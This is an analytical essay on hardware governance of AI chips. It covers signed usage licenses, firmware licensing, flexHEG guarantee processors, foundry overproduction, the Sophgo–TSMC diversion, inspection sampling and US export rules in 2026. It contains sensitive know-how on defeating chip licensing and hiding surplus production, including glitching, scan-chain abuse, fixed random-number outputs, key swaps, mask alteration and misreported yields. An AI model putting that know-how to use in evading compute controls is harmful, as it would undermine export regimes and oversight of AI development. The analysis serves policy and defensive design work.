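In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget, because a block also needs defenses against deliberate disturbances and against attackers who measure its power use. The defenses against power measurement matter less than Ansari suggests, since a circuit that only checks signatures has no secret to leak. Even blocks five times as large would add only 2.5 percent. Fitting thousands of blocks into a layout without slowing the chip may be harder, and Petrie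 acknowledges that they could complicate the physical design.

Sending out the nonces could also be inconvenient. Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes of them at a time, which is consistent with a chip that has about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Operators who keep a data center off the internet may object to any regular outgoing data, because it could conceal other information.

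### Why there is no key to steal

The authorizer's public key is part of the block's wiring, but the private key that signs the licenses never enters the chip. An attacker probing the chip with a laser or an electron beam would therefore learn only the public key, which the authorizer could safely publish. In a logic-locked chip, the same equipment could reveal the internal key.

The SAT attack doesn't help much either. A foundry could take a block's netlist and use a solver to search for a license that the block would accept, but that amounts to forging a signature. Cryptographers have studied that problem for decades and know of no practical method for well-chosen algorithms. An activated chip gives the attacker only licenses for nonces that the chip has already used.

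A large quantum computer could break the signature method in Petrie's main design. Petrie therefore suggests adding some blocks that use other algorithms and some that use no public key. One variant stores a 256-bit secret key in each block. Another stores a long list of secret bits and requires each license to contain some of them. Both bring back the risk that an attacker reads the secrets by probing the chip, but if every block has its own secret, reading one doesn't unlock the others.

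Someone who wants to unlock a finished chip has to deal with the blocks one by one. A focused ion beam could bypass a block, but the wiring of an advanced chip is finer than most such tools can resolve, and Petrie would place the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so a slip could ruin both. Suppose the attacker must bypass all 10,000 blocks, and each edit succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of getting through the whole chip is then

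0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. An attacker who needed to bypass only some of the blocks would have better odds. Glitching, which disturbs the power supply at the moment of a check, would have to work on thousands of circuits that make their checks at different times.

Petrie mainly considers an adversary that is a secret private project with about $1 billion, which has obtained chips and wants to unlock at least 10,000 of them. Petrie places a state that takes part in manufacturing in the "ambitious" threat model. The calculation above doesn't apply to such a state, because a foundry can change all the blocks in the layout files and print the result on every chip.

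### Licensing through firmware

An earlier design, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), puts the license check in firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. It needs no new circuits if the chip already has certain common security features. Each license names one chip by its ID and lets it run for a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, enough for about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

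The chip accepts a license if the ID matches, the signature is valid, and the license number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before. It then counts down the cycles and halts when none are left. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licensing to Secure Boot, a common feature that checks the manufacturer's signature on firmware before a computer starts.

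Petrie's version depends on Secure Boot to stop an owner from replacing the firmware, which stores the authorizer's public key. Anyone who obtained the chip company's signing key could write firmware that skips the license check. An attacker without the key could try to glitch the chip during Secure Boot's signature check, which is a much easier target than thousands of separate blocks.

An owner might also try to install older firmware from before licensing began. The chip prevents this with a counter that stores the lowest firmware version it will accept and can only go up. Petrie would have the factory raise this counter before selling new chips. The design therefore relies on the honesty of whoever sets up the chips.

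### A separate guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a second processor, called the guarantee processor, to monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. The guarantee processor could enforce a limit on the computation used to train a model, or prove to an inspector that the owner had stayed within it. A secure enclosure would surround both chips. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secrets inside and could permanently disable the AI chip.

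Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require new firmware every three months and block the AI chip if none arrives. It could also require a usage license. Both requirements are optional, and a flexHEG that only proves claims about past use wouldn't stop an unlicensed chip from running.

The location of the guarantee processor matters a great deal for overproduction. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that putting it on the AI chip makes it harder to divert chips before the processor is added, because the same masks print both. But they estimate that this version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on it to displace older chips in advanced AI development. They also consider retrofitting as a faster option, for example by replacing the network card that connects an accelerator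 to the rest of a data center, but acknowledge that this may need extra supply-chain security.

The flexHEG reports cover manufacturing more fully than Petrie's two licensing papers. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to buy three processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them, and use the majority result. One dishonest foundry could then not control the result, though it might be able to sabotage the chip.

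### How far the designs had come by late 2026

No published evidence shows that any of these designs has been tested in an AI chip. In April 2026, Ansari classified embedded off-switches and flexHEGs as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie's off-switch paper describes a circuit and estimates its size, but reports no tests.

The rating is slightly harsh on flexHEGs, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but measuring power is a small part of the system. They estimated in 2025 that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators another 2 to 10.

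Firmware licensing should be the quickest to build. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a first version would take three months and a sturdier one six months. Petrie also found from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 seemed to have the necessary features. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent that makes some features of a processor available only to customers with a license. Ansari describes a similar proposal by the research organization RAND, in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires.

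*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a related device that works in hardware, a gate between a processor and a small accelerator for multiplying matrices. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job before releasing any of it and won't accept the same job twice. In tests with a language model, it released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

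This shows that hardware can check permissions often without much delay. It provides little evidence about protection against a dishonest foundry, because El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes the gate's own circuit can be trusted. The gate also shares a secret key with the authority, so it lacks the main advantage of Petrie's blocks.

Building any version into an AI chip requires the designer's help, and NVIDIA, the largest designer, is opposed. It argues that kill switches and built-in backdoors "create single points of failure". The authorizer's private key fits that description, since anyone who stole it could license every chip, and losing it could leave every chip without a license. Petrie proposes keeping backups and requiring several independent parties to sign each license, which reduces both risks but doesn't remove them.

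### Extra chips from unchanged masks

With the embedded off-switch, a surplus chip made from the designer's masks has an allowance of zero and does not work until it receives licenses. One-time activation lets a foundry keep activated chips that it has reported as defective. Under repeated licensing, those chips would soon stop working if the authorizer issued short licenses for the factory tests.

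A foundry could use the test circuitry to bypass this licensing. A block would probably keep its allowance in flip-flops, and if the scan chain included them, the foundry could write in a large allowance without a license. The designer would have to keep those flip-flops out of the chain and test that part of the block another way. Petrie doesn't discuss factory testing.

A random nonce also doesn't identify the chip it came from. Suppose 500 of a customer's 10,000 registered chips have failed. Without reporting the failures, the customer could buy 500 surplus chips and submit their nonces instead. If the authorizer limits the number of licenses, it would still control how many chips run at once, but it wouldn't know that some of them are unregistered. Petrie leaves open how the authorizer decides whom to license. One variant of the block includes a permanent ID in its nonce, which would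 make the substitution easier to catch.

Firmware licensing is weaker against this kind of overproduction because part of the protection is added after the wafer leaves the production line. A plant that sets up its own surplus chips could leave the version counter low and install older firmware with no license check, if the company ever signed such a version for that chip. If the plant also writes the IDs, it could give a thousand surplus chips the ID of one licensed chip. A single license would then work in all of them, because each chip records only the licenses it has used. Petrie's later design avoids this reuse because every block creates its own nonce.

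A flexHEG on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip would keep surplus chips from working if the chip can't run until the guarantee processor has valid firmware and a license. A retrofitted flexHEG doesn't give this protection, because the foundry makes complete accelerators, and those that never receive the extra part have no restrictions.

### When the foundry changes the verifying circuit

Because a foundry manufactures the circuit that checks licenses as well as the logic it controls, a signature check is in one respect easier to defeat than a logic lock. Someone who removes a logic lock's key gates still needs the internal key to know what the circuit should do. The original circuit behind a signature check is complete, so the foundry only has to hold the wire that carries the check's result at "valid" in every block.

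Someone with the whole netlist should be able to find the blocks easily, because each one contains thousands of gates for the same unusual calculation. Petrie suggests using several block designs and layouts, which would lengthen the search, but the foundry would have to search only once for each design.

Two other changes would leave the checks in place. The foundry could replace the random number generators with a constant, so every block in every altered chip produced the same nonce. One genuine license would then work on all of those chips, any number of times. Engels and colleagues described the same attack against EPIC. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one, but the foundry could fix the combined output. The foundry could instead replace the authorizer's public key with its own and sign licenses itself.

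| Method of attack | Logic lock | Signed usage license |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solver with netlist and working chip | Recovers the key of many locks | Would have to forge a signature |
| Nearly correct key | Often gives a usable chip | Doesn't apply, since an invalid license fails |
| Probing | Can reveal the internal key | Reveals only a public key, unless blocks store secrets |
| Open scan chain | Makes the key easier to find | May let the attacker set the allowance |
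| Constant in place of a random value | One activation code can unlock all altered chips | One license unlocks all altered chips |
| Cutting out the lock with new masks | Often requires the key | Requires no key |
| Copying the design | Lock may hide part of the function | No protection |

Petrie proposes guarding against a dishonest manufacturer by auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. Ansari considers tampering at the foundry a more serious threat from a state than editing individual chips, because a change at the foundry affects an entire production run, while editing chips one at a time doesn't scale.

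Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. If a shipment includes 1,000 altered chips, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent.

With 3,000 altered chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one rises to 95 percent. But Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to use the most detailed imaging on only some of the sampled devices. If they imaged one in ten this way, the chance of imaging at least one of the 1,000 altered chips would fall to about 10 percent.

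Sampling would also miss chips made from masks that the foundry altered after completing the order. Aarne and Petrie would therefore need the other part of their plan. It puts cameras and representatives of rival governments inside the factories that make guarantee processors, and it sends inspectors to chip factories at random to look for production lines making unregistered AI chips.

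## Whether activation could stop a foundry from shipping ungoverned AI chips

How well activation works depends on who is trying to bypass it. In the case most favorable to activation, the designer activates each AI chip only after its final test, and the chip then needs usage licenses that its own hardware checks, as in Petrie's still untested off-switch.

### Rogue staff at an honest foundry

Activation works best against employees who steal from an otherwise honest foundry. Someone who smuggles out finished dies, or takes good ones marked as scrap, ends up with chips that do nothing, because each chip would need an activation code and the designer would see the request. A lone employee also can't easily alter the masks, because that takes access to the layout, the mask plant and the production schedule.

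Thieves would then look for chips that are already active. A worker could report an activated chip as damaged and keep it, but it would stop running when its license expired. The designer's own staff are a bigger risk, because an employee with access to the signing system could issue codes and licenses for stolen chips unless several people had to approve each batch.

### A foundry that overproduces from unchanged masks

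Dishonest managers at a foundry can run extra wafers and falsify the reports. But if they use the designer's masks, the surplus chips have the same licensing circuits as the ordered ones, and the foundry can't forge the signatures. The surplus chips stay off as long as they don't work with a wrong key and the foundry can't use the scan chain to write in a usage allowance.

A foundry that can't sell its surplus chips could alter the masks instead. At the prices assumed earlier, new masks would cost as much as the foundry would earn from 400 surplus chips, but only 4 percent of what it would earn from 10,000. Activation therefore makes small thefts unprofitable, but the cost of new masks would not deter a foundry that wants thousands of chips.

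### A foundry that alters the masks

Once the foundry has disabled the licensing circuits in the masks, activation no longer limits how many chips it can sell. But activation still makes overproduction riskier, because more people have to be involved and any of them might report it. Without activation, a few people with access to the test records could hide the extra chips by misreporting yield. Altering the masks requires engineers who can find the circuits, a plant to make the new masks, and trial wafers to confirm that the change works.

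A surplus chip made from genuine masks looks exactly like a legitimate one, but a laboratory that images an altered chip can show that someone changed the design. This evidence deters a foundry only if it expects someone to obtain an altered chip and image it.

### A state that controls the foundry

A government might seize a foundry that holds a foreign designer's files. It would gain the masks and thousands of partly finished wafers, and it might not care whether anyone found out. Activation would cause some delay because finished chips would be locked. Engineers could still use any wafers that had not yet reached the altered layers, and new wafers would take months. The designer could refuse to issue licenses, but that would not stop chips without working licensing circuits. Over time, the state would probably have more trouble getting spare parts, materials and service for its machines.

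A government can also support a foundry that makes chips for domestic designers, in which case a foreign designer has nothing to activate. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, relied mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC to make its Ascend 910B AI chip. By October 2024, SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the chip's main die. The report also estimates that Huawei's own state-backed network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, and that only three other buyers in the world would spend more. Chips from such factories would have governance features only if the Chinese government wanted them.

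### A designer that is itself the evader

The best-documented leak of AI chips from a foundry came through the foundry's customer. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, according to an August 6 letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). The dies went into Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors, although the United States had barred Huawei from such supplies since 2020. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found one of the dies in October 2024. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

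According to the letter, the order was for about $500 million worth of wafers and "millions" of dies, and TSMC faces a potential $1 billion penalty. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 of only "thousands" of wafers. These estimates are hard to reconcile. If 80 dies fit on a wafer, 5,000 wafers would hold 400,000 dies, so millions of dies would require tens of thousands of wafers. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, which would hold 4 million dies. The committee's two figures are therefore consistent with each other, but both come from a later article by SemiAnalysis, which also published the 2024 estimate.

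Activation would not have helped, because the designer, in this case Sophgo, holds the keys. Sophgo could have unlocked every locked die TSMC delivered or passed the codes to Huawei. It would also have kept the activation log.

Logic locking might even have made the diversion harder to catch, because it hides a circuit's function from the foundry. The layout was TSMC's best independent evidence of what it was making. Locking could make it harder to tell from the layout what the logic is for, though it can't hide the die's size or approximate number of transistors.

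An independent authorizer, such as a regulator, could have refused to license the chips. But Sophgo wrote the design and could have left out the licensing circuits. To prevent that, someone, most obviously the foundry, would have had to check the design files before production and reject any large AI chip that lacked the circuits. Activation doesn't provide this check, because it is a way for designers to check on foundries.

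### How few wafers 10,000 chips take

Factories print advanced chips on wafers 300 millimeters across. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A large AI die measures about 800 square millimeters, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For a die of this size, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 64 dies.

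| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 10,000 good dies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 313 |
| 70% | 45 | 223 |
| 90% | 58 | 174 |

Some newer AI chips, including NVIDIA's Blackwell series, join two large dies in one package, which doubles the number of wafers.

A factory that processes 30,000 wafers a month would make 223 wafers in less than six hours. Wafers usually travel in carriers that hold 25, so the surplus would fit in nine. If the designer had ordered a million good dies, the foundry could hide 10,000 extra ones by reporting a yield of 69.3 percent instead of 70 percent. The designer could not tell such a small difference from ordinary variation.

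These 10,000 chips would be worth a lot of money but would not make their owner a leading AI developer. Patel and colleagues put the largest training clusters of October 2024 at about 100,000 chips. Making that many would take more than 2,200 wafers at a 70 percent yield, and some clusters are now much larger.

### The other parts an AI chip needs

To run large AI models, a die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data quickly. At eight stacks per chip, 10,000 chips need 80,000 stacks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply, and they would probably ask questions if an unfamiliar buyer wanted that many. A foundry that also packages chips could get them more easily. If it handles the memory for a million legitimate chips, it could falsely report that packaging ruined 1 percent of the stacks, or 80,000, and use those for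 its surplus chips.

Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory through a layer of very fine wiring. Few companies can do this for large AI chips, and an outside packager would see how many dies arrived. But TSMC does much of this packaging itself, so a dishonest foundry with the same capability would not need an outside packager.

The finished chips also need circuit boards, power supplies, cooling and network equipment. At eight chips per server and one kilowatt per chip, 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers and draw 10 megawatts before cooling. Server makers and the electricity company would know about the project, but many data centers are larger, and suppliers would have no particular reason to suspect that the chips were surplus.

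Software is a weaker barrier. Surplus copies of a commercial chip can generally run the same firmware and drivers as the originals, so a buyer could copy that software from a legitimate machine. The designer might notice the surplus chips if the software reported each chip's identity over the internet, but the buyer could keep the machines offline.

These requirements would stop most rogue employees, who would struggle to get the memory and packaging without help. They matter less to a large company with its own suppliers. Huawei built its processors with TSMC's dies even though it needed all the other parts too. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's state-backed factory network is meant to cover logic, memory, advanced packaging and optics, which would leave fewer outsiders able to notice.

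### Imaging a sample of chips

To look for altered masks, inspectors can compare images of a sample of chips with the approved design. If a share p of the chips is altered and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share altered | 10 chips examined | 100 chips | 300 chips | 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
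| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one ungoverned chip, inspectors need to sample about 3/p chips, where p is the fraction of chips in the shipment that are ungoverned. The size of the shipment hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The laboratory may examine an altered chip without noticing the change. If it has only a 50 percent chance of noticing, p in the formula becomes 0.5p. With 1 percent of chips altered and 300 examined, the chance of detection then falls from 95 to 78 percent.

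The inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves, since a foundry could otherwise send them only unaltered chips. A January 2026 US export rule on sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's H200 already requires an outside laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It confirms technical facts about the product, which is much easier than searching billions of transistors for a small change.

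The last row of the table shows the main weakness of sampling. If all the altered chips come from a separate run that the foundry never delivers, p is zero for the chips inspectors can choose from, so examining more of them doesn't help.

Inspectors would have to find chips from the separate run elsewhere, for example by buying equipment from companies they suspect. TechInsights found the Sophgo dies in a similar way, when it took apart a Huawei processor. One processor was enough because Huawei was selling a product built around the diverted dies. If a buyer kept 10,000 chips in a private data center, investigators would have no product to buy and examine.

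### Counting wafers and guarding masks

Inspectors could detect the separate run by counting wafers. They would record every wafer the foundry starts with a particular set of masks, then account for each die as delivered, rejected or used in testing. At a 70 percent yield, an order for a million good dies takes about 22,300 wafers, so the 223 surplus wafers would add 1 percent. The foundry could claim to have broken that many, so inspectors would need to see the broken wafers and rejected dies, or require the foundry to return them.

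Counting only the blank wafers that enter a factory would be much less useful. The 223 wafers are 0.7 percent of one month's production in the example, and the foundry could attribute them to any of its customers.

Controlling the masks could be simpler. A chip with a missing layer doesn't work, so the designer could lock up a few essential masks and release them only for an agreed number of wafers. This would prevent overproduction from the designer's masks even if the chips had no lock. But the foundry still has the layout files and could make duplicate masks, with or without alterations, at its own mask plant. Inspectors would have to monitor that plant too, which is probably easier than following every wafer because the plant has far fewer machines than the factory it serves.

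On-site inspectors could look for duplicate masks and undeclared wafers. The example factory holds about 90,000 wafers at a time, in 3,600 carriers, if each wafer spends three months there. Inspectors would need to open about 1,000 carriers at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the nine surplus carriers. Checking the factory's production database against the carriers on the floor would take less work, although the foundry might falsify the database.

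Surprise visits make hiding wafers harder, but inspectors need access to the whole site. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. US restrictions applied to one building, while the other could import equipment for older types of chips. An inspector with access to only one building could not rule out production in the other.

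Wafer and mask records may be enough for an honest foundry worried about its staff. If the foundry itself is under suspicion, outsiders have to control the masks and watch the mask plant. None of this works if the state that controls the foundry refuses to admit inspectors.

### What the law required in late 2026

US law deals with the Sophgo problem more directly than with overproduction. On January 16, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Under the rule, foundries and packaging companies that export a logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced technology must presume it is a restricted AI chip unless they have acceptable evidence that it isn't.

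According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer for the Washington think tank CSIS, the evidence can come from an approved or authorized designer, an approved packager, or the foundry itself if it packages the chip. The transistor-count thresholds are roughly 30 to 40 billion, depending on the export date and whether the chip contains HBM. The foundry must also vet its customers and report to BIS.

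Companies headquartered in China can't become approved or authorized designers. Under this rule, Sophgo's own description of its dies would not have been enough. TSMC or an approved packager would have had to vouch for them, or TSMC would have needed an export license.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation that the foundry rule referred to. The journalist Alper reported in August 2026 that this made it unclear whether BIS would enforce the foundry rule either. According to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a loophole in the rule "remains open today". The House Select Committee on China feared that foundries might ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, although its chairman believed that TSMC and others had kept following the rule.

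BIS tightened the rule on November 19, 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A front company that hid a Chinese parent might therefore still avoid the tighter restrictions.

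The controls appear to have had large immediate effects. Morales (2026) writes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance, and that the controls could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC and Samsung until then. An April 2026 amendment by BIS (2026) gave designers elsewhere until December 31 to apply for approved status.

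The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December 2026, addresses smuggling after a chip leaves the factory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to help reveal whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it would not have to be part of the chip. The options include inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defense bill.

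The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Even if the requirements are feasible, they wouldn't reveal undeclared surplus chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a buyer time to move chips before a scheduled visit.

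| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry due diligence rule | In force, tightened in November | Foundries and packagers that export advanced chips; designers that seek approval | Secret production by a dishonest foundry |
| Laboratory review for sales to China | Issued in January | Exporters | Chips outside declared shipments |
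| Chip Security Act | Bill before Congress | Mainly exporters; designers would have to build any feature inside the chip | Undeclared chips |

None of these measures requires chips to stay locked until activation. A foundry that secretly exported surplus AI chips would probably break export law, but these measures don't provide the wafer counts or mask controls that would help catch it.

### Whether the designer alone can guarantee governance features

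One argument for relying on the designer is that it decides what goes into the chip. A few companies design most of the AI chips sold outside China, so a government could reach much of the market by regulating them. If each company built in licensing circuits and activated its chips after testing, the foundry would only have to make chips from the files it received.

Activation can stop a foundry from shipping ungoverned AI chips only if the foundry doesn't alter the masks or the designer can reliably detect changes to them. The designer must also want to enforce the rules, or someone else must control the licenses. Buyers must also be unable to get equally good chips from a designer outside the system. The assumption about masks is reasonable for a company such as NVIDIA, which uses TSMC, a foundry with a reputation to protect.

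The opposing view is that a designer can't guarantee features in silicon that another company makes. The designer can inspect the chips it receives, but not chips the foundry makes in secret. This objection is decisive if the foundry, or a state that controls it, is willing to alter masks and can keep inspectors away. No foundry is publicly known to have done this to an AI chip.

The Sophgo case supports a different objection. Even if the foundry is honest, a designer that wants to evade the rules can leave out the governance features or license its own chips. Rival governments would have a similar concern about each other's designers. A Chinese official, for instance, would have little reason to accept an American company's assurance that all its chips contained working limits.

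A designer that trusts its foundry can therefore handle most of the governance of its own chips, but it can't ensure that other designers' chips are governed. An industry-wide system would need foundries to reject designs that lack the required features. Foundries couldn't govern chips alone either, because they lose track of a chip once it leaves the factory.
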